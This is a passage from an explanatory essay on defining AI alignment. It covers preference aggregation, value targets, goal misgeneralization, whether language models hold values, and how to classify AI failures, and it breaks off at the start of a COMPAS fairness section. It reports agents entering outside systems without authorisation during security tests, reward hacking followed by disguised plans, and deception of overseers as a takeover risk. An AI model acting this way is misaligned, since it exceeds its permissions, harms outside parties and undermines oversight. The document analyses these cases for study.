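| Q | 1 | 100 words longer | 2nd | 3rd | 0.29 |
| R | 0 | 1 word shorter | 3rd | 1st | −0.0007 |
| S | 0 | Same | 4th | 2nd | 0 |

Three users like warnings and two dislike them, but all five prefer shorter replies, other things being equal. They therefore all prefer reply R to reply S, which is longer but has the same number of warnings. The Bradley–Terry model fits their comparisons best with weights of about +0.22 for each warning and +0.07 for every hundred extra words, so it ranks S above R. This violates Pareto optimality, because every user prefers R. It also violates majority consistency, because three of the five users share the ranking P-Q-R-S, and a different pair of weights would have produced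 that ranking.

The fit is best when Q's reward is a little more than half of P's. Warnings alone would make it exactly half, so the training adds a reward for length to make up the difference. The unanimous preference for R over S concerns a single word and is too weak to prevent this. The error in ranking R and S is tiny, but a chatbot trained to maximise this reward would learn to write longer replies, which none of the users want.

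The Pareto failure disappears if the reward model can give each reply any score. Ge and colleagues answer that a reward model is linear in its final step if its learned features stay fixed, so their theorem applies most directly to that case. Majority consistency can fail even when scores are unrestricted, because Bradley–Terry training then ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also notes. With three options, this voting rule gives two points to a voter's first choice and one to the second. Suppose three users rank three replies A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. A gets six points and B gets seven, so B wins even though three of the five users prefer A.

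That result is easier to defend than the Pareto failure. Two users put A last, while nobody puts B last, and a developer might reasonably want to avoid a reply that 40% of users like least. Ge and colleagues' case for the axioms is strongest where people legitimately differ in their values. The standard method makes more sense when people are making noisy guesses at a single right answer, such as which of two proofs is correct.

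They also constructed a rule for linear rewards that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that commits fewer violations than the linear Bradley–Terry model and can handle cycles in the data. But no method can satisfy all the majorities in a cycle, and majority consistency requires nothing there because there is no majority ranking to follow.

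One way out is to ask how strongly people feel. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if every person and the AI have preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the AI always agrees with a unanimous preference, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Suppose the first user in the cycle gives A, B and C utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the second gives them 0, 10 and 5, and the third gives them 6, 0 and 10. With equal weights the totals are 16, 19 and 15, so B wins and there is no longer a cycle. If the third user's utilities count double, the totals are 22, 19 and 25, and C wins. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal. Equal weights still require a common scale for different people's feelings, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any such scale needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

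### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment. They observe that people who compare replies for RLHF are usually judging whether a reply meets a standard, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting what they personally want. Their preferences are evidence about the standard, much as an examiner's marks are evidence about the quality of an essay.

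On this view, an AI system should conform to norms that suit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit uncertainty about what its user wants, help with hard choices without taking them over, respect the user's deeper values as well as the latest request, and avoid harming others. With the smoker, it would probably mention her plan to quit, ask whether she still wants the carton, and accept her answer.

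This proposal has two practical advantages. People may find it easier to agree on a few rules for assistants than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Also, not everyone needs the same assistant, so the three users in the cycle could each have one that behaves as they prefer, without a vote.

One objection is that people won't agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI could follow norms people *would* agree on, that separate systems are often good enough, and that the parties have reason to negotiate at least minimal safety standards. Hypothetical agreement is the weakest of these answers, because somebody has to decide what people would have agreed to. The three users disagree about what a good assistant does. A company could give each of them a setting, but it would still have to choose the default, and the setting wouldn't help people outside the conversation, such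 as the smoker's son.

Agreed norms also need interpretation. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that in a substantial portion of the comparisons used for training, the stated principles conflict or do not favour either reply. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who label such data to judges, because they have to decide which principle matters more. One labeller may give more weight than another to reducing a patient's anxiety. The paper argues that current methods leave too much of this discretion unscrutinised. Two companies could therefore adopt the same norms for a medical assistant and produce assistants that behave differently.

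### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that in a society where people hold different values, AI systems should conform to whatever principles come out of a fair process. They consider two common targets, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", and find both incomplete as guidance for systems that affect many parties in many settings. They also think the usual justification for these targets is of the wrong kind. A developer can tell a user that an assistant is helpful, but this does not justify the assistant's behaviour to a third party who is made worse off by it.

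Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Someone has to decide who takes part, whether future people have representatives, and how to count the votes. Counting the votes brings back the majority cycle, since a fair process may still need a rule for choosing among A, B and C.

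Moving the disagreement from values to procedures may still help. People who disagree about a policy often accept the result of an election, and opponents in a game accept a coin toss. But they have to accept the procedure beforehand, and people have not yet accepted one for AI.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested one way to choose the principles an AI system should conform to. People choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", an idea popularised by the philosopher John Rawls, without knowing what position they will occupy. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people behind the veil chose principles that prioritise the worst-off more often than people who knew their position did. They were also more likely to endorse such choices on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference, while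 political orientation and attitudes to risk did not.

This is good evidence that the procedure changes what people choose, and that they don't regard the result as a mistake afterwards. It can't show that the procedure is fair. Someone who thinks people deserve what they have earned may object that the veil hides the facts that matter.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests focusing less on who takes part in training and more on accountability to the people an AI's decisions affect. Public health officials make controversial decisions without asking everyone first. People generally have reason to accept these decisions because elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. An AI could meet the same conditions even if nobody agreed on the perfect target, though people would still have to agree on what counts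 as a reasonable justification.

### Targets that the system can change

All these proposals become harder to apply when the system influences the people it is supposed to conform to. Micah Carroll and others examined this problem in a 2024 paper on changing reward functions that an AI can influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, also discuss it in their case against preferences.

Suppose one assistant helps a smoker quit over a year, while another makes smoking as cheap, convenient and guilt-free for her as possible. In January she would rate the first plan 9 out of 10 and the second 2. By December, the first assistant has made her a contented non-smoker who still rates its plan 9, while the second has made her a contented smoker who rates its plan 10. The first assistant is better aligned with her January preferences, but the second is better aligned if each is judged by the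 preferences it leaves her with.

If a developer always uses the earlier preferences, the assistant will hold people to views they have outgrown. Using the later ones rewards an assistant for changing people so that they are easier to satisfy. Averaging over time requires weights for a person's past, present and future selves. With equal weights for January and December, the first plan scores higher, by 9 to 6, but the second scores higher if December gets more than seven eighths of the total weight.

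The problem with the second assistant seems to be how it changed her mind. People also change their preferences by learning facts, taking up an art or thinking about what matters to them, and few would want an assistant to prevent that. Developers would therefore have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Carroll's paper, say it is not obvious how.

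Großmann calls the wider problem "performative target shift". He suggests that widespread use of AI may gradually make societies more willing to let AI systems act on their own, and later systems would then have to meet a different standard. Researchers could measure part of this effect by comparing people who use an assistant with similar people who don't. The comparison would show how far the assistant had changed its users' preferences, but researchers would still need a moral view about which changes were acceptable.

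## Alignment: what is supposed to conform

People disagree about what AI should be aligned with, such as instructions, interests or values. They also disagree about the object of alignment, meaning what has to conform to that target. Someone who calls an AI system aligned may be describing its answers, its effects on society, or the goals it acquired in training.

### Three concepts of alignment

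Jha and colleagues distinguish three concepts of alignment. The one closest to everyday engineering is "task reliability", which means that a system does what its developers want. A system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent possible, so a chess program that plays a slightly inferior move would be slightly misaligned. The typical study is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues described language models as "not aligned with their users" because the models could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. They used human feedback to train the models to follow instructions better.

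"Social judiciousness" is about the effects of AI systems in the settings where people use them. A system is misaligned if it creates, perpetuates or worsens undesirable trends in society. The object of alignment here includes the people and institutions around the model as well as the model. In a typical study from 2023, Shibani Santurkar and others compared the opinions that language models express with those of the American public.

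"Takeover avoidance" concerns very advanced future systems. Such a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, for example by hiding its real objective until humans can no longer interfere. Since these systems do not exist yet, researchers look for goals or preferences in existing systems, such as agents that play video games.

The three concepts can lead to different judgments of the same system. For example, a video site's recommender might maximise clicks, as its developers intended, and keep some users watching until three in the morning.

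| Concept | Object | Target | Is the recommender aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that researchers can measure on a task | The developers' intentions | Yes |
| Social judiciousness | The system in real use | An outside moral or social standard | No |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very advanced system optimises for | Anything that does not lead to a takeover | Yes, or the question does not arise |

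### Do the concepts conflict?

Jha and colleagues go further and argue that these ideals compete. Their main example is training a language model to make fewer false statements, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Takeover avoidance is about harm from very competent systems, while social judiciousness is often about harm from incompetent ones, such as chatbots that repeat misinformation.
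2. Training a model to make fewer false statements reduces the harm from misinformation, so it advances social judiciousness.
3. The same training makes the model more competent. A model that understands its own situation better may also be better at deceiving its overseers, or at doing badly on tests on purpose. Without specific countermeasures, the training therefore sets back takeover avoidance.
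4. If an intervention advances one ideal and sets back another, no single ideal can unify them.
5. "AI alignment" therefore covers competing ideals.

Premise 3 is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Jha and colleagues list its size as a question for future research.

The evidence is better for another of their conflicts, in which training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning teaches it to hide its intentions. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, describes such a case. An AI system found flaws in how its programming work was scored and exploited them, writing "let's hack" as it did so. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them.

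One of the three objections Jha and colleagues answer is that the disagreements are only about values, or that a single broad concept covers all three ideals. They reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must find it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. They also think the conflicts rule out a single broad concept.

A milder objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Filtering the training data, for instance, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness while barely reducing task reliability. Jha and colleagues accept this example but doubt that it is typical. Even outside auditors can test for the wrong problem, for example by checking whether a model can copy itself when the real worry is demographic bias. The last objection is that the argument needs data about what researchers do. They answer that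 conceptual work has to come first, because a study of citations can show that two groups of researchers rarely cite each other but not that their aims conflict.

Premise 4 is the weak step. Chemotherapy can shrink a tumour and damage the heart, so it helps one part of health and harms another, but health is still one concept, and a doctor can weigh the two effects without switching between meanings of the word. A chatbot could be reliable, good for society and free of dangerous goals at the same time, whereas nothing can be both "red all over" and "green all over", the comparison Jha and colleagues use for these ideals. The conflict is between some of the methods for achieving the ideals.

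Their reply about takeover also weakens their position. If two researchers disagree about reducing false statements because only one expects a takeover, they may have the same ideal but different forecasts. Two doctors can likewise share an ideal and disagree about how often a drug damages the heart.

A better reason to think that "alignment" has several meanings is that people apply the word to a model's answers, a goal the model has learned, or a society that uses the model. These are different things, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about another, most clearly in the case of answers and goals.

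### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play *CoinRun*, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

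The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to go right. During training, going right and going for the coin had required the same moves and earned the same reward, so nobody could have told the two goals apart by watching the agent play those levels.

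Even the score on the new levels can mislead, because an agent running to the right often bumps into the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent collected the coin in 59% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, so the higher score is little evidence of even partial success.

The agent's goal may have been to reach the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. However, the system also had a component called the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. One part of the system therefore seemed to be directed at going right and another at reaching the wall, which makes it hard to identify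 a single goal for the whole system.

Researchers use this example to explain two terms from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the developers want. Inner alignment means that the goal the system learns matches the training objective. The coin agent had a suitable objective but learned a different goal. The agent that went round in circles in the boat race *CoastRunners* had the opposite problem. It learned to pursue points, as it was trained to, but points were a bad proxy for winning.

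| Agent | Did the training objective match what the developers wanted? | Did the learned goal match the training objective? | Score on the training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoastRunners* boat | No: outer misalignment | Yes | High |
| *CoinRun* agent, with the coin moved | Yes | No: inner misalignment | Low |

This use of "inner alignment" is a little loose. Hubinger and his co-authors were mainly worried about systems that learn to run their own search for ways to achieve an objective, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate this.

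It is also debatable whether the fault lay in the agent or in its training levels, which gave it no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This remedy works well when developers know which two goals to separate, but with a more complicated system they may not think of the right variation.

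Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a system is pursuing a goal at all. It compares the probability that something with a goal produced the system's path with the probability that a rule without a goal did. They tried it on a small grid where the goal could be any accessible square. The test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent which reliably went to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The test needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, which are easy to supply for a grid but hard for a language model, which could have almost any goal.

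### Whether language models have values

LaCroix holds that AI systems have no inherent values, because their "values" are just the objective functions that people program. The coin agent is hard to reconcile with this view, since nobody programmed it to ignore coins and run right. But running right is a very simple goal, and it is less clear whether language models have anything like a system of values.

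Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that they do. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices, using this formula for the probability that a model prefers x to y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

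Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than the alternative's and both σs are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of utilities predicts nearly all of its choices.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. Choosing at random would produce a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. These models also named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time when they answered freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives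 for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had already emerged in AI.

Earlier researchers had given models questionnaires designed for people, with unreliable results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found significant limitations in surveys of models' cultural values and questioned whether the results reflect the model or the design of the survey. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices, which gave more consistent results when they changed the language, the wording or the labels of the options.

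But they did not change the task the model was doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. For example, the models still preferred saving lives to receiving money. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and the ratio between two outcomes' utilities was typically about two and a half times as large in one context as in another.

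Some of these changes affect conclusions about safety. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for no region in news articles, Reddit posts or the condition without a task. Trhlik and colleagues do not know whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. A person ghostwriting a Reddit post might also choose differently without changing their values. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a preference measured in one setting will hold in another.

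*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) surveyed 106 models and reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced ones. It defines a model's values as a preference structure that stays stable across diverse contexts. By that definition, the models that Trhlik and colleagues tested have some broad values, but many of their finer preferences don't count as values.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They test whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, if a model prefers a new park to a free concert, it should also prefer a better park to the same concert. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with the same 30 alternatives. On average, only 59.5% of the series showed no drop in preference for the statement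 as it improved. The models could identify the better versions, because they chose the better one 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly.

The 59.5% figure understates the models' coherence, since one small dip in seven steps counts as failure and most series rose overall. The test can also overstate coherence, because a model that doesn't respond to the improvements at all produces a flat line, which passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80%, but its curves were notably flat, so part of its score may reflect this lack of response.

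Ajayi and colleagues also found that larger models don't always have more coherent values. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Letting the models reason first raised all three scores. On Mazeika and colleagues' simpler measures, coherence did improve with size.

Even coherent preferences may have little influence on what a model does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews several studies in which models' stated values differed from their choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this most directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first worked out which outcomes each of seven models preferred, well enough to predict about 94% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor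 would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Language-model judges compared the results without knowing what had been promised.

Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since telling them that good work was important produced the better piece 77% of the time. When the prize would fund something harmful, the work was worse than with no stated cause and won 40.5% of the time. The models' ranking of outcomes therefore didn't motivate them, although some harmful causes did affect their work. The preferences may still be real, since a conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both.

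*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The 20 models in the study had to perform the tasks they chose, so their choices had consequences. The models showed stable preferences, for example for technical jobs over real estate, and the more capable models had stronger and more coherent ones. Training objectives did not explain some of these preferences, such as one for leisure. This is better evidence than choices between imaginary outcomes, but it concerns which task a model picks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman tested how well a model works once it has a task.

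Looking inside a model doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can contain information about what is better without acting on it. Mazeika and colleagues could predict utilities from a model's internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. But Aghzal and Yao (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that agents' internal activity can show how good each available action is even when the agent picks a worse one. "Good" here means likely to succeed, not morally good, but the same caution applies to moral values.

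*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests the practical standard that attributing a belief to a model is justified if it helps predict what the model will do in new circumstances. The most capable models met this standard in the settings tested, where a single number for the strength of a belief accurately predicted responses to 16 different prompts. By the same standard, current models have preferences, since these predict many of their choices. There is much weaker evidence that these preferences act as goals across different kinds of situations.

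### Leaving goals aside

Song and colleagues mention a common definition of alignment that covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. But scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. Song and colleagues cite Mazeika and colleagues as evidence that AI systems can have consistent and sometimes harmful values, and Khan and colleagues as evidence that tests of values depend heavily on their design. Song and colleagues therefore observe that current research in practice deals only with behaviour, and often uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

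This definition lets people who disagree about whether models have values work on the same problems. It doesn't specify whose intentions count or which situations the behaviour has to cover. The coin agent behaved as intended on its training levels. If the definition covers every situation the agent could meet, the agent was misaligned all along. But no one can test every situation, so testers have to choose which ones to try, and a guess about the agent's goals can help. For example, a tester who suspects that the agent has only learned to run right will know to test it with the coin moved.

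## When a failure counts as misalignment

A system can fail without being misaligned. It may be incompetent or unlucky, someone may be misusing it, or its instructions may be bad. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Better skills would help an incompetent system, for example, but could make a misaligned one more dangerous. The invented examples below involve an AI agent that pays a company's bills.

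| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Incompetence | The agent misreads a decimal point and pays $15,000 for a $150 bill |
| Accident | It makes the right payment, but a fault at the bank sends the money twice |
| Misuse | A dishonest employee tells it to pay a supplier that doesn't exist |
| Badly written instructions | Told to pay every bill on the day it arrives, it pays one that the company is disputing |
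| Misalignment | It knows that large payments need a manager's approval, and forges the approval to finish sooner |

A failure can belong to two of these categories. If the company tells the agent to reduce the number of unpaid bills to zero, the agent might delete them all. The instruction was badly written, but if the agent understood that the company wanted its suppliers paid, it was also misaligned with the company's intentions.

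Whether a failure counts as misalignment also depends on whose intentions the agent is supposed to follow. In the misuse example, the agent is aligned with the employee's intentions but not with the company's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "misuse" for similar cases, in which people tried to use Claude models for scams, surveillance and other malicious purposes.

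### Judging by the result

People often choose between these categories after something has gone wrong, when it is easy to say that nobody wanted the result. Großmann objected to this in November 2026, in the first of his three claims against treating alignment as a problem to be solved. He points out that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed. Unless people establish the intention independently of the result, they can call almost any harmful consequence "unintended". Misalignment would then explain every failure, and nobody could test whether a particular system was misaligned.

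His example is an AI system that invents the transformer in 2000. Researchers actually introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. People in 2000 could reasonably have called the system aligned, given what they knew and wanted. But if transformers later severely damaged society, someone judging by consequences could call the same system misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. It is also unclear when to stop counting consequences. The system could be "aligned" after 20 years, "misaligned" after 40 and "aligned" again after 60.

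Großmann adds that a misaligned system may do no harm. Anthropic describes a possible case from the training of its model Claude Mythos 5, which was buying a ticket in a simulated environment. The model noted that paying with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then did it anyway because the environment was a sandbox (an isolated place for testing). Nobody lost any money, but Anthropic found this kind of reasoning concerning because models may not be able to tell reliably whether their surroundings are real.

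Großmann compares judging by results to hindsight in negligence law, where courts are supposed to judge an action by what people could have known at the time, which is hard to do. In a 1995 experiment he cites, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those asked beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those asked after a flood thought the city had been negligent not to take them.

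Großmann's objection works against anyone who infers misalignment from harm, but other definitions don't. Intent alignment depends on what a system is trying to do. Großmann notes that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. The words "otherwise unintended" still let people decide in hindsight what counts. The Decoder's account of a METR report from May 2026 offers a narrower test. It says the report documented 44 incidents in which agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions". Investigators can check such a claim by looking for evidence that the agent knew what its users wanted.

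### Fixing the target in advance

Großmann proposes settling the intentions or other target before judging the system. But nobody can list every unwanted act beforehand. Suppose the company gives its bill-paying agent a list of forbidden acts that doesn't mention loans, because nobody thought of them, and the agent takes out an expensive loan in the company's name to pay a bill on time. If the list is the whole target, the agent did nothing wrong. If the company replies that it obviously never wanted a loan, it is describing its intentions after the fact, which is what Großmann warns against.

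Großmann accepts that developers can specify a narrow target by listing the actions an agent may take and forbidding all others. This would suit an agent that only pays bills, but an agent with a more open-ended job would keep needing permission for harmless actions that nobody had thought to list.

A general rule is more flexible. "Do not take on new obligations without approval" rules out the loan even though its author never thought of loans. Negligence law works in a similar way. It has no complete list of careless acts, so courts ask what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. But someone has to apply the rule to each new case, usually after the event, and knowing the result may influence them. The company could reduce this risk by showing the judges only what happened up to the moment of the loan. Fixing the target in advance can therefore remove much of the hindsight,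 but the judges would still have to decide what counts as a new obligation, and they might disagree.

### What the models were asked to do

These questions became practical in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission during security tests. In these tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Some security experts disagreed with that kind of description. Mogull wrote in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026) that the AI had gone rogue "to achieve its defined objective", not because it had turned on people. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also said the model was doing what it was asked.

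*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay named after the AI platform that OpenAI's models had entered, accepts that in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told, but argues that misalignment was always going to work this way. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, the AI that turns the whole world into paperclips is also following an instruction, which is to make as many paperclips as possible.

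Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of words. Mogull's position and the essay's are both consistent with the claim that the model pursued success by means its developers didn't want. Whether the model was misaligned depends on the target, since it was aligned with the objective as stated but not with what the developers intended. "Rogue" is also ambiguous. The essay cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. By that definition, a model can be misaligned without being rogue.

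But there is also the factual question of whether the instructions allowed what the models did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the exercise required agents to find the answer in a specified way. One agent wrote during the incident, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they or other agents were doing something unintended. The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that entering Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

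The sample was small, AI classifiers did much of the reading, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show why it acts. However, OpenAI's finding about why the agents carried on points the same way. Most already had the right answer, which they had got by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grading would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. If they were worried about such a check, they presumably knew that there was an intended way.

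Mogull wrote on 21 July, five weeks before OpenAI and METR published this evidence. His description is still defensible if "what we asked" means only getting the answer, but much less plausible if it means the agents thought they were allowed to enter outside systems.

### What the models believed

Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify because the company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when in fact a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions also did not limit where a model could look for the hidden information.

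Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, arguably reasonably. In September, however, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* judged the models' conduct misaligned. By then Anthropic had also found a fourth incident. It thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

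The actions in the first three incidents were the same in July and September. By September, Anthropic had learned more about what the models believed and was also asking whether they had good reason to believe it. The table uses OpenAI's agents and two of Anthropic's models to show how much the definition affects whether a failure counts as misalignment.

| What decides the verdict | OpenAI's agents | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
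|---|---|---|---|
| The literal instructions | Misaligned if the instructions covered only the assigned target | Aligned: no limits on where to look | Aligned: no limits on where to look |
| The developers' intentions | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Intent alignment | Misaligned: agents wrote that they were going beyond the task | Depends on whether it sincerely believed in the simulation | Probably aligned: it seems to have thought it had permission |
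| Reasonable care | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Harm to outsiders | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |

Anthropic's September verdict is closest to the standard of reasonable care. Anthropic even called Mythos 5's assessment of its surroundings "negligent". This is compatible with Großmann's legal analogy, because negligence in law depends on what someone could have known at the time as well as what they believed. The verdict therefore isn't hindsight if it relies only on evidence the model had when it acted.

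Mythos 5 had a lot of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and they judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question about each piece, while the original model did not address the question in 27% of its steps. Anthropic also pointed out in July that security exercises often include realistic details. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, so the charge that it was careless is easier to defend than the claim that it knew the truth.

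Anthropic tested whether the model's stated belief guided its actions by rerunning it from points in the incident with edited evidence. When Anthropic added signs of the real internet, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of runs either way. This suggests that it did not continue because it believed it was in a simulation. Yet when the edited evidence made it unambiguous that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Some of these results would fit a sincere but badly supported belief and others would fit an excuse, so it remains uncertain whether the failure counts as misalignment under the intent definition.

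Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. Adding evidence that the company was real barely helped, reducing the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, the model always answered that nobody had. Apparently it was willing to respect limits but had not checked whether there were any.

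Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented some of the harm. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had said which systems were in scope. Later tests on Mythos 5 only partly support this. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. This failure fits two categories because the original instructions were incomplete and the model also tended to override a clear limit once it had started.

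The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, combines even more of them. The model accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The task was now impossible and the model tried to abandon it, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. It tried to stop seven more times before the run ended. Between these attempts, it entered an outside system without questioning whether it had permission. Anthropic was less concerned about this case than the others, largely because the model had tried to stop.

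A misconfiguration cannot explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. To judge that case by intent alignment, investigators would again need to know what the model thought it was allowed to do, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The standard of reasonable care depends less on the model's beliefs, because investigators can compare the evidence it had with the checks it made.

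## Fairness in predictions about people

Researchers have defined fairness more exactly than AGI or alignment, mostly for tools that predict what people will do. A court may use such a tool to estimate who will commit another crime, and a bank may use one to estimate who will repay a loan. For most of these definitions, anyone who has the predictions and the outcomes can check whether a tool meets them. People still argue about fairness because the definitions conflict and they disagree about which to give up.

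### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this work began with COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe sold to American courts. It scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire that covers past arrests, work and housing, among other things, but not race. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), compared the county's scores with its records of new arrests over two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a flag, meaning a prediction that the person would reoffend.

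| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
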